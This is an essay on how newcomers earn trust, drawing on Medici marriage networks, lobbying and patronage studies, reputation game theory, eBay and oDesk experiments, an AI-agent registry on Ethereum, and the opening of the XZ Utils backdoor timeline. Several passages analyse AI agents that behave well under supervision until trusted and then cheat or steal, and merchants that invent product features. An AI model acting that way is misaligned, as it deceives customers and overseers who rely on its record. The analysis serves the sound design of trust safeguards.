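Suppose Anna has three contacts who do not know each other, and she gives each a third of her time. There are no indirect effects, so each contact contributes (1/3)², or 0.11, and her constraint is 0.33. Now suppose all three know each other and everyone divides their time equally. Each contact also affects Anna through the other two, and each of those routes adds 1/3 × 1/3, so a contact's total is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Squaring that gives 0.31 per contact, which raises Anna's constraint to 0.93.

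Anna knows the same number of people in both cases, but her constraint is almost three times as high in the second. Lower constraint means more room to broker. If only two of the three people she knows know each other, she scores 0.61. A person with only one contact scores 1. A Florentine merchant whose only friends in the elite were the Medici was in roughly this position.

### Forty years, mostly without a plan

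Padgett and Ansell trace the Medici marriages back to 1378, when the city's wool workers rose up and briefly took over the state. Salvestro de' Medici was the rebels' hero. The oligarchs were back in power by 1382 and refused to marry into the old families that had sided with the workers. In 1394, they sentenced a respected moderate to exile for life for trying to persuade another man to keep a marriage agreement with an outcast family.

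An outcast family that wanted to keep its rank could not marry down, and few families of equal rank nearby would marry into it. It could still marry outcasts in other parts of the city. As a result, the Medici's in-laws were respectable families scattered across the city, with few other allies.

But other families had been cast out too. Padgett and Ansell think the Medici stood out because their leaders had spent decades showing that they were harmless. According to Machiavelli, who wrote more than a century later, a crowd begged Vieri de' Medici to lead a revolt in 1393, and he told them to put down their weapons and obey the government. In the 1420s, the oligarchs began to let the Medici marry into their families again. That made the Medici the only major family with ties to both sides.

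The data include 28 Medici marriages. Five took place between 1395 and 1410, seven in the next decade, ten between 1421 and 1429, and four between 1430 and 1434. The other two are undated. Many of the dates are estimates from family trees, but they are accurate enough to show that this half of the party took about forty years to form.

The other half took less than ten years. Between 1424 and 1433, wars with Milan and Lucca brought taxes heavy enough to destroy family fortunes. Neighbours assessed each other's taxes, so everyone needed influential friends nearby. The oligarchs were trying to shift more of the burden onto the new men, and marriage ties among the oligarchs kept most of them from breaking with the others to help. The Medici helped some of the new men who lived near them. About 90% of the new men with business ties to the Medici became active supporters. Desperate people can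 form loyalties quickly, at least towards someone who already has the money and rank to protect them.

Cosimo also lent much of his bank's money to the city during the wars. This made him look like the city's financial saviour, though it may have cost him nothing, because the loans paid better than usual.

Padgett and Ansell argue that "Cosimo de' Medici did not design his centralized party", contrary to Machiavelli, who credited him with deep scheming. In their view, Cosimo did not intend to take over the state until the very end, and he realized only late what his network could do. The oligarchs had created much of that network by deciding whom to shun, and nobody in Florence could see the whole pattern. The earliest evidence of the Medici deliberately manipulating elections dates from 1427.

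I think Padgett and Ansell are right about the early years. At least 22 of the 28 marriages had taken place by 1429, when Cosimo's father died, and he had avoided politics and urged his sons to do the same. The last few years are harder to judge. All four marriages after 1429 were with families in Santo Spirito, a quarter that the oligarchs had neglected. Padgett and Ansell call this learning, but it could equally have been a plan. Cosimo hid his intentions so well that they write "who knows?" about whether he meant the results.

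Even a skilled strategist who arrived in Florence in 1400 knowing every marriage in the city could not have built the Medici network by 1410, because it depended on a war that had not yet started and on whom other families would refuse to marry.

### What a senator is worth to a former assistant

Florence is a single case, so it can't show how much of Cosimo's power came from his ties and how much from his talent. Washington offers a better test. Many aides to US senators later become lobbyists, whom clients pay to influence legislation, and disclosure rules let researchers track how much business each one brings in.

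Such a lobbyist might be selling contacts or knowledge. Years in the Senate teach a person how bills pass, which arguments work and what is in the tax code. Comparing lobbyists with and without contacts would not separate the effect of contacts from that of knowledge, or from that of talent, since a senator presumably tries to hire able people.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studies former Senate staff who became lobbyists, comparing each lobbyist's revenue before and after the senator they had worked for left office. The lobbyist is just as knowledgeable, clever and charming after the senator leaves, and the only change is that their contact no longer has a vote.

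Revenue fell immediately, by 24% on average, and did not recover. The drop was larger when the senator had sat on more powerful committees, as you would expect if clients were paying for access. In a column about an early version of the study, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year.

Revenue dropped suddenly around the senator's exit. A shared cause, such as a decline in the party of both the senator and the former assistant, should have produced a gradual slide instead. The 2010 working paper also rules out a "swansong" effect and the possibility that the lobbyist's troubles caused the senator's departure. According to an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the drop also appeared in a small set of unexpected exits, for which clients could not have adjusted in advance.

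Knowledge of a particular senator does lose its value on the day he leaves. A former assistant may know which arguments annoy him, which county he worries about and when he is bluffing. Clients would stop paying for this knowledge when the senator left, even if he had never done the lobbyist a favour. The committee result does not rule out this explanation, since insight into a powerful senator is also worth more than insight into a weak one. An outsider could pick up some of this knowledge from speeches and voting records.

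In the column, the researchers concluded that lobbyists are paid more for whom they know than for what they know. The evidence doesn't support this, because these lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue after losing a contact. Some of that revenue probably came from other people they had met in Congress, but the study measures the value of only one contact. A quarter of a lobbyist's business is still a lot for one contact.

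Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi also examined whether lobbyists sell access or expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by looking at what lobbyists do when politicians change committees. If a politician moves from health to defence, a lobbyist who sells expertise in health policy should stay with health, while one who sells access to the politician should follow him, even if she knows nothing about defence. They found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they are connected to.

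They also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the other party listen to, so some lobbyists are heard for what they know. But connections went with higher pay more consistently than expertise did. I think the two studies together are good evidence that contacts have a value of their own in Washington, and weaker evidence about how that value compares with that of expertise.

### Jobs and favours from people in power

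The lobbyists used their ties to get business from clients. Under patronage, someone in power gives a person a job or a favour directly because of a personal tie. *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State* includes a Florentine example from 1409. Donato Acciaiuoli, an official posted outside the city, wrote to a friend who had just joined the group that could reduce people's forced loans to the state. He said he was certain the friend would see that the right thing was done for him, given the friend's discretion and their "intimate friendship". He ended the letter by saying he was always ready to do what the friend wished.

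He offered no payment, only the kind of open-ended debt that Bourdieu described.

Doing someone a favour does not necessarily make them loyal, though. Padgett and Ansell found that members of the Florentine elite helped each other with taxes, jobs and court cases almost regardless of party. People who could get favours from several patrons had no reason to be loyal to any one of them. The Medici's most dependable supporters were those who had no other patron to turn to.

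In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), Guo Xu followed the careers of British colonial governors between 1854 and 1966. For most of that time, the minister responsible for the colonies could choose governors largely as he liked, and some colonies paid much better than others. Ministers changed often, so a governor might share a family or school background with one minister and have no link to the next. Xu could therefore compare the same governor when he was connected to the minister and when he was not, much as the lobbying study compared the same lobbyist before and after the senator left.

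Governors connected to the minister were more likely to get a better-paid colony. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Both the advantage in promotion and the worse performance disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930.

The governors' friendships presumably survived the reform, but they no longer brought promotions because the minister could no longer hand out posts as he wished. The lobbyists suffered a similar loss when a senator left office. In both cases, the tie was valuable only while the person at the other end had power and the rules let him use it to help a friend.

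### Perhaps well-connected people are just abler

Clever, hard-working and likeable people make more friends, and they would probably do well even without those friends. If so, ties might be a sign of ability rather than a source of power.

This objection is strongest for Florence. Cosimo was talented, and his patience may have mattered as much as his in-laws. Padgett and Ansell show that money was not enough, since the Strozzi were richer and still lost. Being the pope's banker was not enough either, since the oligarchs exiled the Alberti, who had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici. But neither comparison shows whether a less talented man in Cosimo's place would also have won.

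The objection is much weaker for the lobbyists and governors. A lobbyist's ability does not fall by a quarter the day a senator retires, nor does a governor become more able because a man from his old school has joined the cabinet. If connected governors had won promotion on merit, they should not have done worse in the job.

Ability may still explain how people got their ties. Senators choose whom to hire, and an assistant who was lazy or indiscreet would not have kept the senator's trust long enough to profit from it as a lobbyist. The governors had less need to prove themselves, since some of their connections came from family or school.

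## How long a reputation takes to build in theory

A newcomer with no connections has to earn trust through her behavior. Game theorists have calculated, for simplified settings, how many times she might need to behave well before others rely on her. The number can be small, but it depends on conditions that an AI system may not meet.

### The shop that fights its rivals

In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain with a shop in each of many towns, say 1,000. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market. *Lecture 9* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the payoffs in general form. For example, suppose the chain makes 2 in a town where the rival stays out, makes 0 where they share the market, and loses 1 in a price war. The rival makes 0 if it stays out, makes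 1 if they share, and loses 1 in a price war.

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival knows this and enters. A price war in town 999 therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. This is hard to believe, since it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Wolitzky asks what rival 101 should do after watching the chain fight the first 100.

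Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, offered a solution in 1982. They supposed that rivals see a small chance, say 1%, that the chain is a commitment type, a player who always acts in one fixed way, in this case by fighting. If an ordinary chain always shared the market, a single price war would convince everyone that this chain was the commitment type, and all later rivals would stay away. An ordinary chain could then lose 1 in the first town and make almost 2,000 in the others, so it would fight too.

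Rivals can work out that even an ordinary chain would fight, so they stay away from the start, although they are 99% sure that the chain is ordinary. With these payoffs, they stay away until about six towns are left. By then an ordinary chain has little future business to protect and fights less reliably, so rivals may start to test it. That threshold is the same whether the chain started with 1,000 towns or a million.

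The chain can therefore have a reputation for toughness without ever having fought a price war. But rivals must think there is some chance that the chain always fights. A 1% chance that it always shares the market would change nothing.

### Counting the surprises

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals have to reason through a whole sequence of towns. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a more general result about how well a long-lived player can do by always acting like the commitment type. The player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but has seen all the previous play.

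Suppose a new trader's customers think there is a 1% chance that she is the type who always delivers. Otherwise, she delivers only when it is profitable. Each time she delivers, the customers update their belief using Bayes' rule. Because the first type always delivers, they divide their old belief by the probability they had given to a delivery. If they had thought she was 50% likely to deliver, their belief doubles. It can double six times, from 1% to 64%, but a seventh doubling would take it to 128%. So she can deliver at most six times when customers thought she was no more than 50% likely to.

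More generally, let μ be the initial belief in the committed type. If customers gave a delivery a probability of π or less on n occasions, and she delivered every time, their belief is now at least μ/πⁿ. It cannot exceed 1, so

n ≤ ln μ / ln π

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, another set of MIT lecture slides, proves this step by step. The surprises need not come first or in a row. On all other occasions, customers already put the probability of delivery above π. If π is the probability they require before dealing with her, they will turn her away at most n times.

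How confident a customer needs to be depends on the stakes. Someone who gains 10 dollars from a good delivery and loses 10 from a bad one needs to be more than 50% sure that the delivery will be good. If a bad delivery would cost 90 dollars, the customer needs to be more than 90% sure, and if it would cost 990, more than 99%.

| Confidence the customer needs (π) | Most surprises if μ is 1% | Most surprises if μ is one in a million |
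| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6 | 19 |
| 90% | 43 | 131 |
| 99% | 458 | 1,374 |

Initial suspicion matters much less than the stakes. Customers who start out 10,000 times more doubtful need only about three times as many surprises, but if higher stakes raise the confidence they need from 50% to 99%, the limit rises about seventyfold. An AI that people found very strange might therefore win their trust in small matters fairly quickly but still need hundreds of good results before they could sensibly rely on it for anything important. If people were certain that no AI could be committed to honest dealing, μ would be zero and no record would change their minds.

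Each period in this result is one observed interaction rather than a day. A software agent might finish 43 small jobs in an hour, but an auditor who publishes one report a year would need 43 years to reach the same number. Each customer must also see the earlier results and know that the same party produced them.

The earlier work should also resemble the new job. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compares two hypothetical AI agents. One has done 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. The other has done only 50 debugging jobs but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li would choose the second agent to audit code that protects 10 million dollars.

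Even a short run of surprises may not be worthwhile for an impatient trader. If she values each later interaction at 99% of the one before, the business remaining after six lost sales is worth 94% of what it would have been worth from the start, and after 43 it is worth 65%. If she values each at only 90% of the one before, these figures fall to 53% and 1%.

The customers can be right to expect the seller's next delivery even if they think she delivers only because it is profitable.

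### Good conduct that proves too little

A customer who buys once needs to predict only one delivery, but an employer who will depend on a worker for years also needs to predict how she will behave once he depends on her. Wolitzky points out that the Fudenberg–Levine result can fail here, because the employer may suspect that she will behave well only until he trusts her and then betray him. If he suspects this, he should keep refusing to trust her, however long she behaves well.

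The same worry applies to giving an AI system control that people could not easily take back. A trustworthy system and a patient untrustworthy one would both behave well under supervision, so a longer supervised record may do little to tell them apart. The result does hold again in some versions of the model. For example, if every kind of situation occasionally arises by chance, the employer eventually learns how she behaves in all of them.

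Chance can also undermine a reputation that someone has already built, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004. When a parcel is late, a customer often cannot tell whether the seller or the post was at fault. After a long run of good deliveries, customers blame the post for one late parcel, so the seller can cut corners once with little harm to her reputation. She then does it again from time to time, and in the very long run customers learn that she is not the committed type. She may still have done well overall, because most of the value of her profits, as judged at the start, comes before that happens.

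This result seems too pessimistic, since many old firms still have good reputations. Wolitzky describes an alternative model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers remember only the last few dealings. Their trust in the seller grows the longer she goes without exploiting anyone. Once nobody remembers her exploiting a customer, she does it again and the cycle restarts.

Partners can limit such losses by starting small. In the economist Joel Watson's 1999 model, partners who are unsure of each other begin with low stakes and raise them while neither betrays the other. A customer who starts with a 10-dollar order and doubles it each time will pass 3,000 dollars on the tenth order. Someone who cheats early takes little, but a patient cheat may wait for the tenth order, particularly if the stakes rise quickly. Chishti and colleagues suggest similar treatment for AI agents with no history, such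 as giving them their first tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can do little damage.

Starting small works less well if a cheat can come back under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied these replaceable names, or "cheap pseudonyms", in 2001. If a cheat can gain 50 dollars and return the next day as someone new, newcomers have to lose at least 50 dollars for cheating not to pay, perhaps through lower prices or worse treatment at first. They called these losses dues. Honest newcomers have to bear them too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. The dues could be lower if each person could have only one pseudonym and never replace it.

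### Proving yourself without a history

A newcomer can sometimes avoid the wait by sending a signal. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can see applicants' education but not their ability. Suppose a certificate leads to extra pay worth 50,000 dollars. Earning the certificate takes time and effort worth 30,000 dollars for an able person and 70,000 for a less able one. Only the able person will bother, so employers can rely on the certificate as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful.

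A costly signal is informative only if it costs the unfit more than it is worth to them and costs the fit less. If anyone could get the certificate for 30,000, all applicants would, and it would no longer distinguish between them.

A hard test can be a good signal of an AI's skill, because a weak system would struggle to pass. It is weak evidence of honesty, since a capable system that intends to cheat can pass as easily as an honest one. A deposit is a better signal of honesty, because a cheat who is caught loses all of it, while an honest party gets it back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. For a deposit to work, someone must be able to detect the cheating and have the power to keep the money.

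### When a good name is worth cashing in

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents that sell services and could easily replace their identities. It separates the level of a reputation, which is how good the ratings are, from its maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. An agent with a perfect score from three jobs has a high level but low maturity. The amount of business an agent gets depends on both, and in the paper's numerical examples it equals the square root of their product, with each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

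In each period, an agent can work honestly for a fee or steal some of what customers have entrusted to it. If it cheats, it loses some or all of its reputation and may have to pay to start again. A better reputation increases both the future income the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal.

Their baseline numbers show how the second effect can outweigh the first. An honest agent earns 6% of the business it handles. A cheat takes 70%, pays a reset cost of 0.05 and restarts with a level and maturity of 0.01 each. If each period is worth 90% of the one before, and reputations change so slowly that a cheat never recovers, their formula gives an agent with the best possible reputation 0.60 for staying honest forever and about 0.66 for cheating. An agent whose reputation brings 40% as much business gets 0.240 from honesty and about 0.235 from cheating, so customers would be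 safer with the less reputable agent.

If each period is instead worth 95% of the one before, the agent with the best reputation gets 1.20 from honesty and still 0.66 from cheating. Without a deposit, temptation rises with reputation when the share of business an agent can steal exceeds the value of all its future fees per unit of business. An agent can steal 0.7 per unit, and its future fees are worth 0.6 in the less patient case and 1.2 in the more patient one, so temptation rises with reputation only in the less patient case.

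A deposit can also make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose the less patient agent must put up a stake equal to 20% of its business, and tying up that money costs it 3% of the stake each period. The agent now gets 0.54 from honesty and about 0.45 from cheating. However, Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes make honest agents put less effort into their work, because keeping customers becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

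Raising the reset cost also discourages cheating. In the simulations, forcing a cheat to start again under a new identity generally deterred more cheating than lowering its score under the old one, because the old identity kept its maturity. A forced restart works only if rebuilding a reputation is slow or expensive, since an agent that can buy a convincing history the next day loses little by starting over.

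These results come from a model that uses chosen numbers rather than data on real agents and leaves out fake reviews. They still suggest that a long, good record does not always make an agent safer to trust, because even an agent with an accurate record may have been waiting for enough business to make cheating worthwhile.

### A public register for AI agents

Gatta and colleagues use ERC-8004 as their main example, a standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents with no previous dealings could find and assess each other. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and links it to a description of its services, the reputation registry stores customers' ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks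 of an agent's work.

The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that the first 10,000 agents registered within 7.7 hours and belonged to only 394 digital wallets. One address submitted 645 of the 980 ratings those agents had received by the time of the study.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations made on Ethereum and two other blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed at least one service. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

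Ratings were also cheap to fake, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the same account, but anyone can open more accounts, and Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers as probable false identities. One version of the standard limits scores to between 0 and 100 and requires an agent's permission before a customer can rate it. The software in use does neither. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

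The standard includes a warning that simple averages are open to abuse, and its designers expected others to build better scoring systems on top of it. But at the time of the study, the registry met neither requirement of the Fudenberg–Levine result, because its ratings were not a reliable record of conduct and its permanent numbers did not tie an agent to anyone who would suffer if it cheated.

### Copies and new versions

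An AI system that runs as many copies could accumulate results much faster than a person. If a thousand copies shared one record and each did one job in a morning, the system would have more results by midday than the 458 in the table. For its reputation to grow that fast, customers would have to accept that the copies behave alike and be able to see the results that quickly.

Doing the jobs all at once would also waste much of the advantage, because the calculation assumes that each customer has seen the earlier results. A thousand customers approached together would all start with the same doubts, and most might refuse. The copies would do better to begin with the few customers willing to take a risk, publish the results and then approach more. More jobs also bring more chances to fail. If each job has a one in a thousand chance of going badly wrong, at least one in a thousand jobs will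 fail 63% of the time. In the simple model, one failure to deliver proves that a trader is not the committed type.

A new version of an AI model raises the opposite problem, because the system that earned the record may no longer be the one doing the work. Some reputation models allow for this by letting a player's type change at random. Wolitzky cites a 2012 result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson that such a player can always do about as well as a newcomer facing more doubtful customers. If customers initially gave the committed type a 1% chance, and the type has a 1% chance of changing in each period, the comparison is with a newcomer whose customers start at one in 10,000. At 50% confidence, that raises the limit from 6 surprises to about 13.

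This loss is small, but the result assumes that changes are rare and random. A company chooses when to release a new model, and customers who know about the release may reasonably start judging its reliability from scratch. How much they should rely on the old record depends on how similar the two versions are, which outsiders may find hard to judge.

Customers may also not know that anything has changed. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's owner can transfer its identity or update its description while keeping the same number. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents. Many of these may be innocent, since Xiong and colleagues found platforms that registered identities in bulk and then passed them to other accounts. But someone could also buy an agent with a good record and put a different model behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity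 include its operator and its model or software version, which would at least let customers see which results belong to the system they are about to use.

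## Sellers on eBay and freelancers on oDesk: what a first record is worth

Online marketplaces are a good place to test these theories because people there routinely buy from strangers and everyone can see the same records. On eBay in the early 2000s, the buyer usually paid before the seller shipped the item. After each sale, the two could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Every listing showed the seller's net score, which was the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Newcomers started at zero and had a sunglasses icon next to their name for 30 days.

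Most early studies found that sellers with better scores got higher prices. But experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and have better goods, so the higher prices might have little to do with the scores.

### One dealer, eight accounts

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having the same dealer sell under different names. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no history and put together 200 pairs of similar lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. He randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and sold the other under a new one.

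The experiment lasted twelve weeks and produced 198 usable pairs. Opening bids ranged from about $5 to $50, and the two lots in a pair were never on sale in the same week. Buyers got the same information and service from all eight accounts.

Swanson's established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to 17%. The established account did better in 81 pairs and a new account did better in 58. The rest were ties.

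Some or all of this premium may come from old customers who trusted Swanson because of their own dealings with him rather than his public score. People who had rated him before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established account, but only 11% on the new ones.

Even if the whole premium came from the score, being unknown was a fairly small handicap. Still, the handicap seems larger than the risk justified. On one day in 1999, only 0.71% of sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating. If each of those badly rated sales had been a total loss, the average loss across all the sales would have been about 11 cents on a 15-dollar lot. But complete beginners may be riskier, and only about half of buyers left ratings. The rest of the discount may work like the dues that newcomers pay in theoretical models.

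The new accounts collected up to 17 positive ratings each during the experiment, with no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The benefit must start somewhere between 17 and 2,000 ratings, but the experiment can't show where. Earlier studies had conflicting results. A study of golf clubs found that each extra positive rating helped much less than the one before, which suggests that the early ones matter most. A study of collectible coins found that positive ratings made no difference.

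In a smaller experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each. These accounts then sold 14 of 35 lots, while similar accounts without any negative ratings sold 16 of 35, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers had good reason to care about bad ratings, because in the 1999 data, one earlier neutral or negative rating raised the chance of another from 0.71% to 2.5%. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score and didn't click through to the details.

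### After the first complaint

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. Sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 ten weeks later without the negative rating and 43 with it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less damage.

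The two studies' results may differ partly because eBay changed what buyers saw. According to Resnick and colleagues, an early version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

However, Cabral and Hortacsu did not assign complaints at random. A seller who takes on too many orders may send parcels late, and the delays may cause both the complaint and the loss of customers. Later complaints arrived faster, which could mean that sellers try less hard once they no longer have a clean record to protect, or that the trouble had started before anyone complained.

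Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Those who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a good reputation, as in the model of AI agents by Gatta and colleagues, while others may have had failing businesses. In an earlier working paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) noted that some sellers who leave may come back under a new identity. They also described sellers who built up a record by buying rather than selling, which was possible because eBay added a person's ratings as a buyer to their ratings as a seller.

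### Ten hours of data entry

The eBay dealer could sell postcards from his first day under a new name, but newcomers to freelance work often cannot get hired. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) tested how much one job would help newcomers by hiring many of them at random.

She did this on oDesk, a website where employers hired remote workers from around the world. She advertised jobs of up to ten hours copying census records into a spreadsheet, and 3,767 people applied at 3 dollars an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and compared them with the other 2,815. About three quarters of those she hired had never had a job on the site.

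Each worker who did the job got a public rating from one to five, based on measures such as speed, accuracy and whether they met the deadline. Pallais scaled the ratings to match the usual ones on oDesk, which were generous. Half of those she hired could get only a bland comment that they had been a pleasure to work with. The other half could also get details of their performance, but only if they earned at least a four, because her university's ethics committee did not allow detailed comments on people with low ratings.

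The table shows how each group did over the next two months, excluding the experimental job itself.

| | Not hired | Hired, bland comment | Hired, detailed comment possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners who found other work | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Beginners' average earnings | $10 | $27 | $30 |
| Experienced workers who found other work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

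One small job almost tripled both beginners' chances of finding other work and their earnings, even though the figures include the 18% of hired workers who never returned the file or logged any hours. But 70% of the beginners she hired still found no other work in those two months, and average earnings were only 27 dollars.

The detailed comments made little difference to beginners on average, though they helped experienced workers a lot. Among workers rated four or five, a comment that someone had met the deadline raised their later earnings by about $24, and a comment that they had missed it lowered those earnings by $35.

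The timing suggests that the ratings caused the improvement. While the workers were doing the job, other employers could see that Pallais had hired them but not how well they had done, and the workers got no more offers than anyone else. They got more in the week after the ratings appeared, less than two weeks after starting the job. They are unlikely to have learned much from ten hours of typing. Being hired also encouraged them to apply for more jobs, but that doesn't fully explain the extra offers, because each application was also more likely to succeed.

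The job cost Pallais an average of $16.64 per worker. Across beginners and experienced workers, being hired raised later earnings by about $20 after two months and $66 after six. Other employers had little reason to make this investment, because the first to hire an unknown worker takes the risk, while the worker and later employers get most of the benefit. Pallais had no use for the finished spreadsheets, but she estimated that the market as a whole gained from the experiment.

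### Getting the first customer

Pallais's workers skipped the hardest step, getting hired, because she chose them whether or not they looked promising. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (2025) shows how hard that step can be. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu created four data-entry profiles on a large freelancing site, two for beginners and two with a work history, and used all four to apply for each of 703 jobs. In each pair, one applicant asked for the employer's full budget and the other for 80% of it.

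Employers were much less likely to respond to beginners than to experienced applicants. A lower bid made employers more likely to read an application and reply, especially when it came from a beginner. The researchers estimated that a beginner who always bids low would earn twice as much in the first year as one who always asks for the full budget.

Few beginners bid low, because many fear that a low price will make them look like poor workers. In a separate experiment, 5.5% of beginners bid below the budget, but 20.5% did when the job advert said that the employer would not judge quality by price. In a simulation, a typical beginner needed about 200 applications and $290 in fees to learn from experience how employers respond to low bids.

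An AI system that had read the study could bid low from the start and avoid most of those 200 applications, but an employer would still have to accept one of its bids.

On oDesk, workers could also join an agency, usually run by an established freelancer who took a share of their earnings. Pallais cites research showing that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more from it. The agency's reputation gave newcomers this advantage, which disappeared once employers could see ratings of each worker's own performance.

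### AI sellers, so far mostly in simulations

Researchers could easily repeat experiments like these with AI agents by posting identical profiles, describing half of them as AI and seeing which ones get work. But so far, the evidence about AI agents' reputations in online markets comes mainly from simulations.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market in which agents build reputations through the results of their earlier jobs. It argues that new agents may face slow uptake, low pay and few chances to learn from real work, because customers have little experience of them and benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in real jobs. This is plausible, and Pallais's beginners were in a similar position, but the paper does not measure how customers behave.

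In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants edit a product listing over several rounds to maximise their long-run sales, which depend partly on a star rating. The merchants are not told that making up product features lowers the rating, so they have to learn this from the results. This kind of experiment can show how AI sellers respond to ratings, but not whether real buyers would trust an AI seller or how large a discount those buyers would want.

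The eBay experiment suggests that buyers might not notice if one owner ran several AI sellers. Swanson ran eight accounts for twelve weeks, and no bidder told him they had noticed.

### Why a bank asks for more

Ratings work well for postcards and data entry because a buyer soon finds out whether the goods or work are satisfactory, and loses little if they aren't. An oDesk employer could check a few rows of a spreadsheet and stop the job at any time. A freelancer's next job was also likely to be similar, so the rating was relevant to it.

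Buyers may need to trust the seller less if someone else has checked the goods. One of the studies that Resnick and colleagues reviewed found that a seller's negative ratings made trading cards less likely to sell, unless a professional had graded the cards. An AI agent whose work is easy to test could benefit in the same way.

A bank is in a very different position. If it would earn 10,000 dollars on a good loan and lose 200,000 on a bad one, it needs to be more than 95% sure of the borrower, and it may not find out for years whether it was right. Forty small bills paid on time show that she is organised, but not what she will do with 200,000 dollars. The bank therefore asks for proof of income, property it can seize, and a legal identity so that it can sue her. The property and the legal identity limit its losses if it has misjudged her.

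The results of a ministry's decision may take a decade to appear, and by then nobody can separate the adviser's contribution from that of the economy or the next government. Many of the people harmed by bad advice also had no say in choosing the adviser. Whoever makes the appointment may have to defend it to auditors or parliament, and excellent ratings for small jobs are a weak defence.

A board of directors chooses a chief executive once every few years, and it can't try out ten candidates for a week each and keep the best. Most of what it knows about a candidate's past results also reflects luck and the work of colleagues, so it wants to hear from people who have worked with the candidate for years and whose own reputations will suffer if they recommend someone bad.

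A single good rating does not get a newcomer far in working up from small jobs to large ones. Two months after the experiment, the beginners Pallais had hired and given a bland comment were asking for an average of $2.25 an hour, compared with $2.03 for those she had turned away. About half of the later work done by the people she hired was more data entry.

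## Jia Tan and XZ Utils: two years of real work under a false name

On 29 October 2021, a volunteer programmer using the false name Jia Tan proposed a minor, harmless change to XZ Utils, a program that many versions of Linux use to compress files. Fourteen months later, Tan could change the program without asking anyone. In February 2024, Tan used that position to add a backdoor, a hidden way in that could have given an attacker control of a vast number of computers if it had spread.

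XZ Utils is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes, but only a maintainer can accept them. In 2021 the sole maintainer was Lasse Collin, who had led the design of the file format and looked after the program as an unpaid hobby. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that the project's chat channel had about ten active members.

### From the first patch to the backdoor

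Most of these dates come from Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). A patch is a proposed change to the code.

| Date | Event | Time since first patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first patch | |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin adds a change by Tan to the program | 3 months |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" | 8 months |
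| 30 November 2022 | Collin lists Tan as a maintainer | 13 months |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds changes directly | 14 months |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a new version | almost 17 months |
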